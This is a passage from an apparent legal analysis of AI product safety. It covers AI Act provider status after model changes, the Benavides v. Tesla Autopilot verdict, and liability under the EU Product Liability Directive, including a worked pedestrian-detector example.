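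Under Article 25, the supplier might also have become the provider of the medical product. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that status. The manufacturer could argue that the supplier did this by replacing the model. The supplier would answer that it changed only its own model and may not have known about the medical product. The supplier's answer seems stronger, because Article 25(3) makes a manufacturer that sells a product under its own name the provider of the AI in it. But the text does not clearly rule out the manufacturer's argument.

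If a medical product is exempt from the high-risk duties because it was on sale before August 2028, replacing its LLM could well count as the significant design change that ends the exemption, no matter who makes the change. A manufacturer could therefore lose the exemption because its supplier retired a model.

Even a planned update to one product can cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first system's maker improves its accuracy for elderly patients, following a plan that the system's assessment covered. The risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed them. It isn't clear that either product has undergone a substantial modification. The two makers may also have no contract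 with each other, because the hospital connected their systems.

### Fixing the version in the contract

The simplest protection against silent updates is a contract that fixes the exact version of the model, but the product then misses improvements. Kirschner and colleagues warn that certified products may fall behind uncertified ones, and the one configuration that significantly outperformed Prof. Valmed used a newer type of model that reasons before answering. An old model with known weaknesses can still be the safer choice if the manufacturer has designed the product to account for them.

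Suppliers also eventually retire old versions. Suppose a supplier gives three months' notice, but the manufacturer needs three months to test the replacement and the notified body needs another six to approve it. The product would have no approved model for six months. The manufacturer should negotiate a notice period long enough for both its own testing and the notified body's review, with access to the new version from the first day. If no supplier will agree to that, an open model on the manufacturer's own servers may be the only way to keep the product available.

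## Who pays after harm: the Benavides v. Tesla verdict and the EU Product Liability Directive

When a product injures someone, a court may have to decide who pays, even if the safety rules left it unclear who should have controlled the hazard. A Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash, so Tesla owes a third of the victims' compensation, plus a much larger sum in punitive damages. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, the maker of a defective car can owe a victim the full compensation even if the driver was also to blame, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

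### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign, crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

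The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). But it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. The dispute was therefore more about how the car should have responded, and whether Autopilot should have worked on that road, than about perception.

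Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. He admitted that he had not been looking and could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The victims' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, as other drivers had crashed at the same junction.

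The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent, that Tesla did too little about it, and that manufacturers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. They did not have to show that Tesla was the only or even the main cause. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention. He often pulled over, briefly put the car in park and turned Autopilot back on. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

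### Standards, warnings and the operational design domain

Both sides relied on guidance from SAE, the engineering society that defines the automation levels. Tesla cited the part that makes a Level 2 driver responsible for watching the road and deciding when to use the system. The victims cited the definition of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature is designed to work. SAE's levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the system but do not set a minimum safety standard, so meeting the description of Level 2 could not show that Autopilot was safe enough.

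The owner's manual was more useful evidence. It warned that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Tesla used this to show that it had warned McGee, while the victims used it to show that Tesla knew its system's limits and let drivers exceed them by allowing Autopilot on county roads. The victims' argument is more convincing because Tesla controlled the software and could have enforced its own warning. It also undermines the assumption in the hands-off driving case that making drivers responsible for choosing suitable roads is enough to control the hazard.

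After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers better. Tesla did not respond. NHTSA later found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla then recalled the software but still did not restrict it to suitable roads.

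Tesla's best technical argument was that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped. Its expert tested this by driving cars towards parked vehicles. The judge kept the daytime tests at 25 mph from the jury because they were too unlike the crash. She allowed the night-time tests at about 60 mph, although the cars' driver assistance was off. That comparison was fair only if the driver had disabled Autopilot's braking by pressing the accelerator, which the two sides disputed.

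### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for the victims | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | $242.57 million |

McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

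After the verdict, Tesla asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or a changed award. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business and insurance groups filed in support of Tesla, sets out what the victims said was missing from the car:

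- software that prevented Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, known as geofencing
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The brief argues that none of these was standard in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by what was known at the time. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. That objection is reasonable for the braking feature, and the developers of SMIRK had the same concern. It does not apply to geofencing or the camera, which could have been designed to warn the driver or end the assistance gradually. The brief also says that McGee overrode every safety feature, but the two sides disputed before trial which features were still working.

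The punitive damages look more vulnerable on appeal. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages partly because Autopilot met industry and regulatory standards, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the facts of the two cases nearly identical. Florida also generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. If the appeals court applies it only to Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit drops to $127.71 million and the total award to about $170 million.

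The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to justify any punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least apply the lower limit, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

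### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 law still governs older ones. As first published, the directive covered only products placed on the market after 9 December, and the old law covered only those from before that date, so neither applied to products from the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

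Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law. The German government, for example, approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

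The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals confirm that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and that an AI Act provider counts as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the defects the software causes.

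The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover discrimination alone, or damage to property used only for work. If the face-recognising lift serves an employee badly because of her skin colour, she would therefore have to seek compensation under another law, as would the owner of the unmanned plant whose tank burst.

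A component's maker is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component was defective, it made the whole product defective, and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its integration. The component's maker has a defence if it proves that the defect is attributable to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. This defence does not apply if the defect came from a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the matter was within the manufacturer's control. A third party's updates count as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or agreed to them. A company whose contract lets a model supplier make changes without notice could therefore be liable for a change it never knew about.

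### A worked example: the detector at dusk

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking hits a pedestrian at dusk in 2027, and her lost earnings, care and other costs total €600,000. The driver was looking at his phone. The supplier of the pedestrian detector followed ISO 26262, and an investigation finds no hardware fault or software bug. The carmaker skipped the ISO 21448 analysis, which might have revealed the detector's weakness at dusk.

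She can sue the carmaker, the supplier or both. If one of them is based outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. She would probably claim from the driver's insurer first, because motor insurance is compulsory in the EU. An insurer that pays her can take over her claim and sue the manufacturers.

A claimant under the directive must prove that the car was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so. This helps the claimant because the braking system is meant to prevent collisions.

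Under the EU Product Liability Directive, if an injured person presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the carmaker to disclose its test results and design documents. In some circumstances, the court must also presume that the car was defective unless the carmaker proves otherwise.

| When the court presumes a defect | Would it help the pedestrian? |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has | Only if the carmaker holds something back, because it can't disclose an analysis it never did |
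| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Not because of ISO 21448, which is voluntary |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm | Doubtful, since the carmaker would argue that an occasional miss is normal |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect is likely | Probably her best chance |

The last presumption suits learned components well. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI system works. She still needs evidence that a defect is likely. Tests in which the same model repeatedly misses people at dusk would be much better evidence than her crash alone. Once she has established the defect, the court will also presume that it caused her harm if the harm is typical of such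 a defect. For example, being hit by a car is typical of the harm caused by a detector that misses pedestrians.

The carmaker could argue that no detector finds everyone and that a better product on the market does not by itself make this one defective. Both points are true, but the first is hard to use without data on how many misses are normal. The carmaker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with available scientific knowledge. This argument would probably fail, because the test is whether the most advanced accessible knowledge could have revealed the defect, and ISO 21448 describes how to look for such weaknesses. Member states can also keep or introduce rules that remove this defence for certain products.

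A warning in the manual about poor light would not be enough to make an otherwise defective car safe. The driver's use of a phone would not reduce what the carmaker owes the pedestrian, because the directive does not let a manufacturer pay a victim less when someone else was also at fault. Tesla would therefore owe all of the compensation in a case like Benavides, rather than 33 per cent. Only the pedestrian's own fault can reduce her claim. If the court held her 20 per cent responsible for stepping out without looking, she would receive €480,000.

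If both manufacturers are liable, the claimant can collect the full amount from either. The two companies then divide the cost between themselves under national law and their contract.

| What the evidence shows | Who owes the pedestrian | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The detector worked as the carmaker specified, but the car relied on it in conditions it could not handle | Carmaker | Carmaker |
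| The detector was worse at dusk than the supplier had promised, and the carmaker did not check | Both | Both, in shares that depend on national law and their contract |
| The same, but the supplier is a small software company and the carmaker has waived its right to recover the money | Both | Carmaker, unless the supplier has already paid and cannot recover its payment |

The first row fits the facts best if the carmaker never asked for a detector that worked at dusk. The supplier could argue that its component was not defective or that the carmaker's design caused the defect. The supplier's case would be weaker if it knew about the problem and said nothing. A written specification stating how many people the detector is allowed to miss at dusk could settle the dispute, so both companies have a reason to agree on one before the car goes on sale.

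Joint liability also protects the pedestrian if the supplier goes bankrupt. The carmaker would have to pay all her damages, even if the detector was the main cause of the harm, and would recover little or nothing from the supplier.

### What compliance proves

The supplier's ISO 26262 work is good evidence that a random hardware fault or a software bug did not cause the crash, but weak evidence about how well the detector works at dusk. A court can consider a voluntary standard when it decides how much safety people are entitled to expect, but following the standard is not a defence in itself, and ignoring it does not create a presumption of defect. The pedestrian can still use the missing ISO 21448 analysis to argue that the carmaker could have found the problem.

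Complying with the AI Act would not automatically protect a manufacturer either. The manufacturer is exempt only if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect, which will rarely be true of rules as general as the one requiring "appropriate" accuracy. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption that the product meets the Act, but not that it is free of defects under the directive.

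Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The EU specifically mentions products that lack legally required logging equipment. A lift sold under the AI Act's high-risk rules without automatic logs could therefore be presumed defective after an accident. For a car or a forklift, the same would be true only once the sector's rules required such logs, so a gap in safety law can also make it harder to win compensation.

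### Can liability replace duties beforehand?

The Product Liability Directive covers manufacturers and some other companies in the supply chain, but generally not those who use a product. If a hospital lets mammography software clear scans without a radiologist and the software misses a cancer, the patient may have to sue the hospital under national law and prove it was at fault.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have helped with such claims by allowing courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output or failure to produce an output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect Parliament and the Council to agree, and it did so later that year. Industry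 critics had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

The Benavides case shows why some people want courts to play a larger role in product safety. No rule required Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and the National Transportation Safety Board could only recommend it, but a jury could still hold the company responsible. Liability can address hazards that no regulator foresaw, and it lets the manufacturer, which usually knows the product best, choose how to fix them.

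The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that engineers and safety regulators should oversee design choices. It warns that juries judge old products with hindsight, and that Tesla might have reduced its risk by offering no driver assistance. Tesla could also have reduced that risk by enforcing the limits in its own manual, so the verdict does not simply punish innovation. But the concern about hindsight is fair, and a clear rule in 2019 on where such systems could operate would have helped both Tesla and the people on the road.

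Court cases are also slow. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and cars with the same system were on the road throughout. Although the award was large for the victims, it was small relative to Tesla's value. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) compared the $200 million with Tesla's estimated value of $1 trillion. The $200 million is 0.02 per cent of that value (the firm's own percentage is 100 times too low).

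Liability gives a company a financial reason to fix a hazard only if enough victims sue and win. Suppose a better detector would cost €20 per car across 500,000 cars, or €10 million, and would prevent 24 injuries costing €600,000 each. The injuries would cost €14.4 million, so the improvement is worth making. But if only half the victims win compensation, the company pays €7.2 million and saves money by leaving the detector as it is. Cancers missed by software are even less likely to lead to claims because patients may never learn of the error, whereas a duty to test the product before sale applies whether or not a victim discovers what went wrong.
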